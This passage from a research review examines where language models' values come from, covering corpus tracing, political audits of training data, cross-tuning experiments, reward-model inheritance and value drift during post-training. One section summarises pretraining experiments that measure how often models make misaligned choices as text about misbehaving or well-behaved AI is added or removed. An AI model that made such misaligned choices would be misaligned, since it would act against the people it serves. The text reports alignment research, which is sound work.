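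3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the question and answer.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 26,382 English answers that OLMo-2-32B gave to moral questions. Of the retrieved documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. These percentages do not by themselves show that the model's moral reasoning comes almost entirely from pretraining.

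However, the pretraining corpus is also far larger than the others, so it would supply most of the matches even if every token were equally likely to match. The token counts that Liu and colleagues give for this model allow a correction:

| Stage | Share of retrieved documents | Tokens searched | Share of tokens searched | Retrieved share divided by token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 96.4% | 4,575 billion | 99.23% | 0.97 |
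| Midtraining | 0.8% | 34 billion | 0.74% | 1.1 |
| Post-training | 2.8% | 1.6 billion | 0.035% | 81 |

The post-training data produced about 81 times as many matches as expected for its size in tokens, while the pretraining data produced slightly fewer than expected. When size is measured in documents, the post-training figure falls to 52, but either adjustment reverses the impression given by the raw counts.

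The same retrieval shares would mean something different for a model with a different proportion of post-training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used 45 billion tokens in post-training, which is about 0.7% of all its training tokens. If 2.8% of Olmo 3's matches came from post-training data, that would be only about four times post-training's share of the tokens.

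Even the corrected figures don't measure influence. The midtraining count leaves out sources that were already in the pretraining data, so a web page used in both stages counts only as pretraining. Post-training data consist of answers to questions, so they share stock phrases with any answer a chat model writes. Farid and colleagues found that some matches were either reasoning templates, such as "Step 1:", or wording repeated from the prompt.

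Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched the retrieved text. Of those matched tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its moral decision. Correct and incorrect judgements overlapped with the training data to almost the same degree. Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgement.

The search also misses text that makes the same point in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than the rival method at finding the source, because each new name broke up the match. Moral arguments vary even more in wording. For example, "Put your family first" and "no job is worth missing your children grow up" make a similar point but share no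 phrase the search could match.

As a control, the researcher could write the opposite answer to each question in the same style and trace both versions. If "take the promotion" and "stay with your family" match the corpus equally well, the matches reflect how the model writes rather than what it values. The researcher could also trace answers from another company's model through OLMo's corpus as a second control, because a match there can't show where that model learned its answer.

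Comparing languages requires a separate correction for each one. Only 18% of the documents retrieved for Russian answers came from OLMo 2's main web crawl, compared with more than 90% for English. Farid and colleagues suggest that relevant Russian text may be more concentrated in the later stages of training. Testing this would require the number of Russian tokens in each stage, because the table's totals count mostly English tokens.

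### Auditing the opinions in a corpus

To audit a training corpus, a researcher samples documents, classifies the position each one takes on an issue, and compares the balance of positions with the model's own position. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to label about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets.

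For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they calculated

$$S = \frac{\text{supporting documents} - \text{opposing documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{opposing documents}}$$

If 70 documents support a policy and 30 oppose it, $S$ is 0.4. The study measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, asking each in 72 versions and sampling 30 answers per version. It then correlated each dataset's eight scores with those of the model trained on it.

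| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning document | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | Olmo 3 SFT | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 DPO set | Olmo 3 DPO | 4.46 | 0.93 |

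The correlations are high, but they are imprecise because each is based on only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The correlation for Pythia is not statistically significant, and Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the model's many invalid answers.

A larger problem is that the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's positions would probably correlate with Olmo's corpus almost as strongly as with Falcon's own. To show that a model's positions come from its own corpus, a researcher would have to find that the positions match that corpus better than the others. These corpora are too similar for that test to have much power.

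Ceron and colleagues chose datasets that don't overlap, yet the datasets lean in the same direction on every issue. This fits the idea that web text gives all models similar opinions, even when developers select and filter it separately. But the three pretraining collections are not fully independent, because all of them draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the same page can appear in several of them.

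The audit also found that only about 2.5% of the post-training documents were politically engaged, compared with 5.4% in pretraining, but those documents leaned left more heavily. Ceron and colleagues argue that the match between data and model is already established in pretraining, since the correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 with SFT. However, a correlation doesn't measure how strong the positions are. A base model that barely favours welfare and a chat model that always favours it could have the same correlation with the data. The Olmo base model had the same leanings as its chat versions, but its signal was weak, so post-training may have strengthened opinions that began in pretraining. The signal could also have been weak because the base model had difficulty following the prompts.

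The document labels may also be biased, because they came from language models that may have political leanings themselves. On news articles with human labels, the models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. That error would make the corpora look less left-leaning than they are. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction in the three pretraining datasets where such a count was possible.

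### Pretraining identical models on altered corpora

Searches and audits can only find associations. To test whether a type of text causes a value, researchers have to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without that text. Two recent experiments did this with text related to AI, and each then used the same post-training for all its models.

In the experiment described earlier, Tice and colleagues varied how much text about well-behaved or misbehaving AI the models were trained on. They also tested whether the effect extended to situations that the added documents didn't cover. On questions for which they had generated no documents, adding text about well-behaved AI cut the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while adding text about misbehaving AI had no effect.

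Tice and colleagues also removed ordinary web text, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. This lowered misaligned choices on the same questions from 40% to 22%. The result is more relevant to real models than the result from synthetic documents because it concerns text that people published, though the blocklist may also have removed other material.

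The added documents still had an effect after post-training. When the post-trained models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. Tice and colleagues trained each version with only one seed, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the seed alone is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

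Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to measuring a value profile. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had a Qwen model follow it when writing short first-person comments on web documents. They added comments to about 10% of the documents, which increased the training text by only 0.55%. One 3-billion-parameter model received the comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, a third in both, and two received none.

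After identical SFT, the researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas and ranked 16 values by how often each model's choices favoured them. The two models that had received comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The other three ranked learning and creativity highest, including the one that had received the same comments only in midtraining. One of those three had learned nothing from the harmful web documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, so removing that much ordinary text did not change which values ranked highest.

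Minder and colleagues also compared these rankings with those of six commercial and open models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of a list. The model that received comments in both stages averaged 0.69, above the 0.51 expected by chance. The models without early comments scored below chance.

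This is some evidence against the simplest version of the web-text explanation, because ordinary web text followed by SFT did not give a 3-billion-parameter model the same priorities as leading assistants. It may do so in larger models, though. The effect of a corpus evidently depends on scale, since even comments from the start did not change the ranking in a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the experiment. The rankings are also short, and Minder and colleagues did not repeat the training with other seeds.

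**An effect that is small in the base model can be much larger after post-training.** Before SFT, the model trained with comments from the start made misaligned choices only 2.8 percentage points less often than the unaltered model. After SFT, the gap was 18.2 points. A researcher who tested only the base models would have concluded that the comments had little effect.

The larger gap appeared only when the SFT answers also followed the constitution and included similar comments. With ordinary SFT answers, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Pretraining and post-training therefore interacted strongly, and crediting the result to pretraining alone would be misleading.

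Another test better isolates the contribution of pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which the article was relevant. The model that had seen the article in pretraining still cited it 21% as often as it did after the full SFT, while the unaltered model never cited it. Citing a rule is easier than following it, but the knowledge of the article must have come from pretraining.

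**The two experiments got different results on when to add text.** Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding documents near the end of base training, while Minder and colleagues changed value priorities only when they added comments from the start. The difference may be due to how closely the added text resembled the test. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems making the kind of choice that the test presented. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalize further to apply them to dilemmas.

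The effects outlasted some later training. After training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry course, all of Minder and colleagues' models followed the constitution less well, but those with early comments still followed it better than the others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning but not behaviour learned in pretraining.

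Chatbots wrote the added text in both experiments, so the effects could be partly distillation. Minder and colleagues' smaller models offer a partial check. When the comments were in the third person, or were simple summaries, the models followed the constitution about as poorly as the unaltered model did. Training on chatbot-written text was therefore not enough by itself to make the models follow the constitution better. A stronger check would compare the chatbot's comments with human-written comments that express the same principles.

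Neither experiment altered the text most people mean when they say models learn values from the web, such as advice columns, religious writing and political arguments. A direct test would, for example, remove most documents that defend divorce from the pretraining data and check whether the model's score for divorce falls and stays lower after post-training.

### The Pile as a control for chatbot text

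Chatbot output on the web complicates any claim about pretraining, because opinions that a model learned from AI-generated pages would look like an effect of human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, up from a low share before commercial language models spread in late 2022 and early 2023.

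EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a dataset it assembled in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't have learned values from modern assistants. If Pythia shares a preference with recent base models, chatbot text isn't needed to explain it. A preference that appears only in recent models could come from chatbot text, but also from their larger size or better data. Pythia models also answer value questions poorly and have no chat versions. A researcher who wants to make one should use answers written by people for supervised fine-tuning, because chatbot answers would reintroduce chatbot influence.

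Later open corpora are less suitable. The main web collection in OLMo 2's pretraining data comes from crawls made before 2023, so a checkpoint from the end of pretraining may be a useful second control. But OLMo 2's midtraining data include mathematics problems written by GPT-4o and about 6.5 billion tokens that a Qwen chat model rewrote. Olmo 3's web text is more recent, and Ettinger and colleagues report that one collection of synthetic mathematics makes up 10.7% of its midtraining mix. Mathematics contains few opinions, but a model can still learn how an assistant talks from the explanations.

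The influence of other models is hard to trace even when the data are public. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents a system that reads papers, code and dataset descriptions to find every model that helped to create another. Across four open releases, the system found 1,060 links between models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, training data for the Allen Institute's research assistant DR Tulu trace back to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another dataset. Even the developers did not know about some of the links.

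These counts are minimums because they include only what developers have documented. Adhikesaven and colleagues also found differences between the files developers released and the ones they used in training. Before searching or auditing a corpus, a researcher should therefore check that the public version is the one the model was trained on.

### How far the results apply to other models

The models in these studies are much smaller than commercial assistants, and the size of an effect can change with scale. Minder and colleagues found an effect on value rankings that was absent at 1.7 billion parameters and clear at 3 billion. If a study of DataDecide's models found that the corpus had no effect on values, it would therefore be weak evidence that the corpus has no effect in larger models. Positive results in small models are more useful, but they still need repeating at larger scales.

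Applying the results to another developer's models also requires knowing what those models were trained on, but developers often disclose less about a new release than about the previous one. Islam and Zaman's October 2026 audit, *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, drawn from ten of the families, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

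DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Meta named the data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for Llama 3.1. The 27 releases with public weights but limited information about training averaged 5.2 points, while the 14 more fully open releases averaged 16.1. None of the 27 documented the mix of subject areas in its corpus well enough to meet the criterion, so a researcher can't estimate how much text on moral questions two such models share.

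A stable score can also hide a loss of information that matters for research on shared values. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 lost credit on the criterion for documenting which other models its base model depends on. A low score means that the documents don't meet a criterion, and the developer's practice may not have changed. Even so, outsiders now have less information to tell whether two models learned from the same text or the same teacher model.

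## Crossing base models with fine-tuning data

Researchers who don't know what text a base model was trained on can still control its later training. They can fine-tune each of several base models on each of several datasets, then check whether the resulting models' values vary with the base model or with the dataset. Itzhak and colleagues call this *cross-tuning*. Unlike in comparisons of released models, the researcher chooses the data for each base model and can compare the base models on the same datasets.

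### The procedure

The smallest version uses two bases and two datasets:

1. Choose bases and datasets that produce different scores on the trait under study. If all the models would answer alike, swapping the data can't reveal anything.
2. Fine-tune every base on every dataset with the same settings, and repeat each combination with several random seeds.
3. Give every model the same questions and record its profile.
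4. Check whether profiles are closer among models with the same base or among models with the same dataset, and compare both with the distance between seeds.

Itzhak and colleagues crossed two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, with two fine-tuning datasets. Flan turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions and answers, while Tulu-2 is a curated set built around longer conversations. Developers had already fine-tuned T5 on Flan and OLMo on Tulu-2, so the experiment added the two missing combinations. With three seeds for each of the four combinations, it produced twelve models. On four A40 GPUs, each run took five days for OLMo and ten for T5. The twelve runs took about 8,600 GPU-hours in total, a small fraction of what the nine pretraining runs of the full design would need.

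The study measured 32 cognitive biases instead of values. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version that contains a biasing element. In the anchoring test, the neutral version asks what share of some equipment a manager should allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A model has a positive score if the irrelevant number raises its answer. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no effect. The 32 scores form a vector, which researchers can analyse like a value profile.

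Three of the biases show what the results can look like. Each score is the average of three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect depends mainly on the base model. Averaged over datasets, OLMo scores about 0.38 higher than T5, while changing the dataset changes the score by about 0.04. The lowest of the six OLMo runs (0.32) is above the highest of the six T5 runs (0.29). Belief bias also depends mainly on the base model, but the researchers chose this test because the original fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 had moved in opposite directions on it.

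Information bias, the habit of seeking information that can't affect a decision, is high only in T5 models fine-tuned on Flan. This looks like an interaction between base model and dataset, but it could be noise, because the three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.38, 0.38 and 0.13.

### Testing whether models group by base or by dataset

To summarize all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues labelled the twelve models by base, then by dataset, and calculated how well each set of labels fits the distances between them. Their main measure is the *silhouette score*. For one model it is

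$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the model's average distance to the others with its own label and $b$ is its average distance to those with the other label. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, close to 0 if they overlap, and negative if models tend to be closer to the other group than to their own.

The researchers calculated it for the vectors of 32 biases and for longer vectors of 6,000 scores from individual scenarios:

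| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |

K-means, an algorithm that looks for groups without using labels, found two groups in the scenario scores that matched the two base models with only two exceptions, so the base model is the most visible division in the data. The fine-tuning dataset also had some effect, since grouping by dataset was significantly better than chance in a permutation test on the scenario scores, though not on the 32 biases.

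**A score of 0.104 indicates weak separation.** By a common rule of thumb, a score below 0.25 means there is no substantial grouping. The score is low because models with the same base were, on average, only 11% closer together than models with different bases (1.183 versus 1.327).

Most of the distance between two models comes from the seed. The twelve models form 12 pairs that differ only in seed, 18 that differ in seed and dataset, 18 that differ in seed and base, and 18 that differ in all three. If base and dataset each add a fixed amount to the distance, the published averages imply a distance of about 1.15 between two models that differ only in seed. A different dataset adds about 0.06 and a different base about 0.15, so the base matters about two and a half times as much as the dataset.

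The score is low partly because the analysis compares seeds individually, so random variation in 32 separate biases accumulates in every distance. A silhouette score from a noisy test therefore can't be compared directly with one from a more stable test. Averaging the three seeds of each combination before comparing would reduce this variation, but would leave only four profiles to compare.

### Reasons the base model may look too important

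Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated the base model's influence.

**Architecture.** OLMo generates text with a single network that reads from left to right, while T5 uses one network to read the prompt and another to write the answer. They also differ in size, so the effect of the base model may not come from its pretraining text.

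A second comparison uses six models that other groups made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The two base models are close in size and design. On the scenario scores, the silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset, so the pattern doesn't depend on T5's unusual architecture. But six models are too few for a permutation test to reach the usual threshold for significance.

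**Light fine-tuning.** The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could keep a model closer to its base than ordinary fine-tuning would.

The scores suggest that this happened with T5. Google's fully fine-tuned Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while the new T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.19 on both. Across all the biases, the new models' average scores correlated with those of the fully fine-tuned originals at only 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. The new models achieved at least 85% of the originals' improvement on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, so a model can evidently gain most of the accuracy without gaining the same biases. The six Llama and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned, so light training is unlikely to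 explain the whole pattern.

**Similar datasets.** Tulu-2 includes samples from both Flan and ShareGPT, so the datasets in each comparison partly overlap. Two datasets with nothing in common might have produced a larger effect.

The fine-tuning dataset could matter more for values than for biases such as anchoring. Few fine-tuning examples have anything to do with anchoring, so a model can learn little about it at this stage, but many express views about honesty or family. Some evidence supports this. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models on eleven mixtures of opinions. In one set of questions covered by the training data, the two base models exaggerated the majority opinion by almost the same amount, 12.1 and 11.5 points.

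### Reward models and the values of their base

Reward models allow a more direct test of values. Developers usually make one by training a language model on human preferences, so its scores may reflect the original model's values as well as those preferences. If developers then use the scores to train a chat model with a different base, they could transfer values from one model family to another.

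Christian and colleagues tested this on the ten released reward models described earlier. They used a psychology dictionary of words for two kinds of concern. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "skills". *Communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friends". The reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst.

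When the question was about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A reward model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would not show this reversal, because it would rank them highly for every question. The difference between the families was medium-sized (standardized effect of 0.40 to 0.43).

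A second dictionary, of moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher as the best thing, while Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. When the models ranked words as the worst thing, the difference between the families reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher as both the best and the worst thing, which may reflect a general tendency to rank those words highly more than a moral priority.

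**The same split appears before reward training.** Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns from the first dictionary that are single tokens in both families, and compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to them as answers. Both the pretrained and chat versions showed the same preferences as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing.

The researchers also wanted to find the largest differences between two models without choosing the words in advance. The log of the ratio of two models' probabilities for a word can be read as the reward that would turn one model into the other. On its own, this ratio gives too much weight to words that neither model would use. They therefore multiplied it by the word's average probability in the two models:

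$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose one word's probability rises from 0.3 in the first model ($p$) to 0.6 in the second ($q$), and another's rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The log ratio is 0.69 for the first word and 6.9 for the second, but the weighted scores are 0.31 and 0.000003. To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score recovered all ten.

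They then compared three chat versions of Gemma 2 with seven of Llama 3 on the question about the greatest thing ever. In all 21 pairs, the score was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", so Llama favoured freedom more than Gemma did. The gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B to see whether training could remove the difference. They trained both with the same settings on the same two non-overlapping preference datasets. This is a cross-tuning design that uses preference data instead of SFT data.

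In the run with 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few as both models moved towards each other. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through the run, and the rest of the gap remained.

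The final results depended much more on the amount of data than on its source:

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen against either | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, another training method | More than 630,000 | Remains large |

The figure of about 100,000 pairs is therefore specific to two bases and one pair of traits. Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap from the others did not narrow with the 77,000 pairs. Another group trained the reward models in the last row, using a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. That method may also preserve the base model's values, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would fail in ordinary training.

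The experiment's design also makes the threshold uncertain. Each point is one trained model, so seed noise could move it, and the training curves come from a single question. Every run went through its data twice, so the runs with more data also had more training steps. The 77,000-pair run levelled off early, which suggests that extra steps alone would not have closed the gap. Repeating a small dataset for as many steps as the largest run would test this directly.

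### Whether the base model's values come from pretraining text

Christian and colleagues describe the difference as inherited from pretraining. Their evidence clearly shows that reward models inherit something from the models they start from, but tracing it back to the pretraining text is harder, for two reasons.

All the controlled runs started from chat versions, so the gap at the start of reward training could include values from Google's or Meta's post-training. The pretrained versions already show the split, but they don't show how much post-training added to it.

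The other is that both small pretrained models learned from larger ones. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind writes in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it pretrained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models by distillation. Instead of learning only from the token that actually comes next in a document, such a model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all the possible next tokens. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

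$$L = -\sum_{w} T(w\mid c)\,\log S(w\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the preceding text, $w$ a possible next token, $T$ the teacher's probability and $S$ the student's. If a document reads "the greatest thing in life is freedom", ordinary training raises the probability of "freedom". If the teacher gives "love" 0.4 and "freedom" 0.1 at that point, distillation trains the student to make "love" four times as likely as "freedom", regardless of which word the document uses.

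The small Llama model was also distilled. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them to match the token probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. Comparing the pretrained Gemma 2 2B with the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B therefore means comparing two models distilled from different teachers. In describing this step, neither company says whether the teachers were base models or chat models. If they were chat models, even the "pretrained" versions could contain values from post-training.

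Distillation probably didn't create the difference between the families. The Gemma Team pretrained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without distillation, and its chat version shows the same preference for "love" over "freedom" relative to Llama. But this result doesn't rule out distillation, because a larger teacher model wrote most of the answers in Gemma 2's SFT data. A better test would compare the word probabilities of the pretrained Gemma 2 27B and the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which would need no training and could use the same 82 nouns.

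Newer models may have the same problem, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes distillation during pretraining. Before attributing a difference between two base models to their web text, a researcher should check their technical reports to see whether either was distilled from a teacher model.

### Base, feedback data and training method in one experiment

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, added the training method as a third factor. They trained the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on one of two preference datasets. UltraFeedback's synthetic judgements favour truthful answers that follow instructions, while in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people judged helpfulness and harmlessness. The training method was either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model,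 giving eight combinations of model, dataset and method.

The trait was the balance between honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight replies, including indirect ones such as "not amazing". The researchers explained these choices with a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker prefers replies with a high total utility:

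$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is high if the listener can work out the true rating, $U_{\text{soc}}$ is high if the reply implies a good rating, and $U_{\text{pre}}$ is high if the reply makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. That balance, $\phi$, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The researchers fitted $\phi$ and the weights on these three terms to a language model's choices at regular checkpoints during training, which gave a short value profile for each checkpoint.

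Qwen put more weight on information and less on appearances than Llama did, with both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information in both models, and HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the dataset shifts the course set by the base model but doesn't make the profiles converge, and that the base model may have an outsized influence compared with the dataset or the method.

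The cautious wording is justified. The error bars cover the fitting of the cognitive model and three ways of phrasing the questions, but not different training seeds. Each run made a single pass through the data. As in the reward-model experiment, each "base" was a chat model that had already been through a full round of post-training, so some of its persistent influence may come from that earlier post-training.

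The one exception to the lack of convergence was with PPO, where all four combinations of model and dataset ended with $\phi$ near 0.7. With DPO, Qwen's $\phi$ was almost 1 and Llama's was lower. One possible explanation is that the dataset had less effect under PPO because every run got its rewards from the same model, ArmoRM, which had been trained on parts of both preference datasets.

ArmoRM is also one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied. It is built on Llama 3, so the Qwen models trained with PPO were learning from a Llama model's scores. If reward models pass on their base model's values, this could make Qwen more like Llama without any shared pretraining text. The experiment can't confirm this because the preference data used to train ArmoRM could have had the same effect. Repeating the PPO runs with a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same preferences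 would separate the two explanations.

### Shared tendencies that crossed designs miss

In all these experiments, models with different bases remain different after identical fine-tuning, at least with moderate amounts of data. This is good evidence that the base contributes to the differences between models. It is little evidence about the common shift, because comparing one model with another cancels out any tendency that appears in every combination.

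The published scores contain several such tendencies. In the cross-tuning experiment, the framing effect and in-group bias are both positive on average in all four combinations of base and dataset. The Llama and Gemma reward models differ on agency and communion, but both families have more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers (3.67 against 2.33 for Llama and 5 against 0 for Gemma). In the politeness experiment, the PPO models all ended near 0.7 on the scale from kindness to information, while people asked to be informative scored 0.49 in an earlier study with a slightly different rating scale. Comparing bases and datasets doesn't explain any of these similarities.

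Measuring models before and after fine-tuning can reveal a shared change that comparing only their final scores would miss. Itzhak and colleagues tested how much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an invalid argument. The OLMo and T5 base models scored 0.00 and 0.03. After their original fine-tuning, on Tulu-2 and Flan respectively, they scored 0.53 and 0.39. Both scores rose substantially, even though the base models and fine-tuning data were different. The clustering analysis left this test out, and including it would have shown only the 0.14 difference between the final scores.

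Some of that rise may have a simpler cause, because a base model that can't follow the questions will answer at random and also score zero. A crossed design could test for this by adding a control for each base model, fine-tuned only on examples unrelated to the trait. If the controls also score around 0.4 or 0.5, learning to answer questions was enough to bring out the shared bias. If they stay near zero, the bias must have come from something in both Tulu-2 and Flan.

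## Changing the post-training data while keeping the base model fixed

Cross-tuning compares the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data. A simpler experiment starts from a single base model and varies only the post-training. Any difference between the resulting models that exceeds the noise floor must come from post-training. Testing regular checkpoints also shows when the models' values change.

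### The procedure

1. Choose one base model and one thing to vary: the dataset, the mixture of opinions in it, or the training method.
2. Train a copy of the base model on each version, with the same settings and several random seeds.
3. Save checkpoints along the way and ask each one the same value questions.
4. Record how far the answers move and how early in training they do so.

It is hard to vary only the opinions in post-training data, because two popular SFT datasets also differ in size, topics and style. The cleanest experiments change a single component. Dierking and colleagues, for example, ran reinforcement learning six times for each cultural disagreement they studied, changing only the reward model and keeping the questions, prompts and answer options the same.

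Researchers can make one comparison using existing Olmo 3 models, without training new ones. Karouzos and colleagues list four RL-Zero models that the Allen Institute trained from the same base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix. Comparing their value profiles would show whether the type of task rewarded affects a model's values.

This design can't measure what pretraining contributes, because every copy had the same pretraining. Repeating it with a second base model at least shows whether the effect of post-training depends on the base.

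### How far and how early values move

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through post-training, two from Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They tested each checkpoint with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions, for example 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

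They describe the change in a stance with two numbers:

$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start}), \qquad \eta_s = \frac{\text{steps until } v_s \text{ is close to its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

Here $v_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$. The *drift magnitude* $M_s$ is the change in $v_s$ over a training stage. The *drift time* $\eta_s$ is the fraction of the stage that passes before $v_s$ enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

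Bhatia and colleagues trained each base model on two SFT datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks). On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

The change may have been even faster than the drift time suggests, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, and 9% of the WildChat run's roughly 6,000 steps is about 540. By then the model had seen about 69,000 examples, half as many as in the whole Alpaca run, so WildChat's larger size can't explain why it produced neutral answers and Alpaca did not.

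The stances in the datasets are a better explanation. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's expressed support. Qwen models shifted in the same directions as Llama models. This is direct evidence that a shared SFT dataset can give different base models similar stances, even when its creators meant only to teach instruction following.

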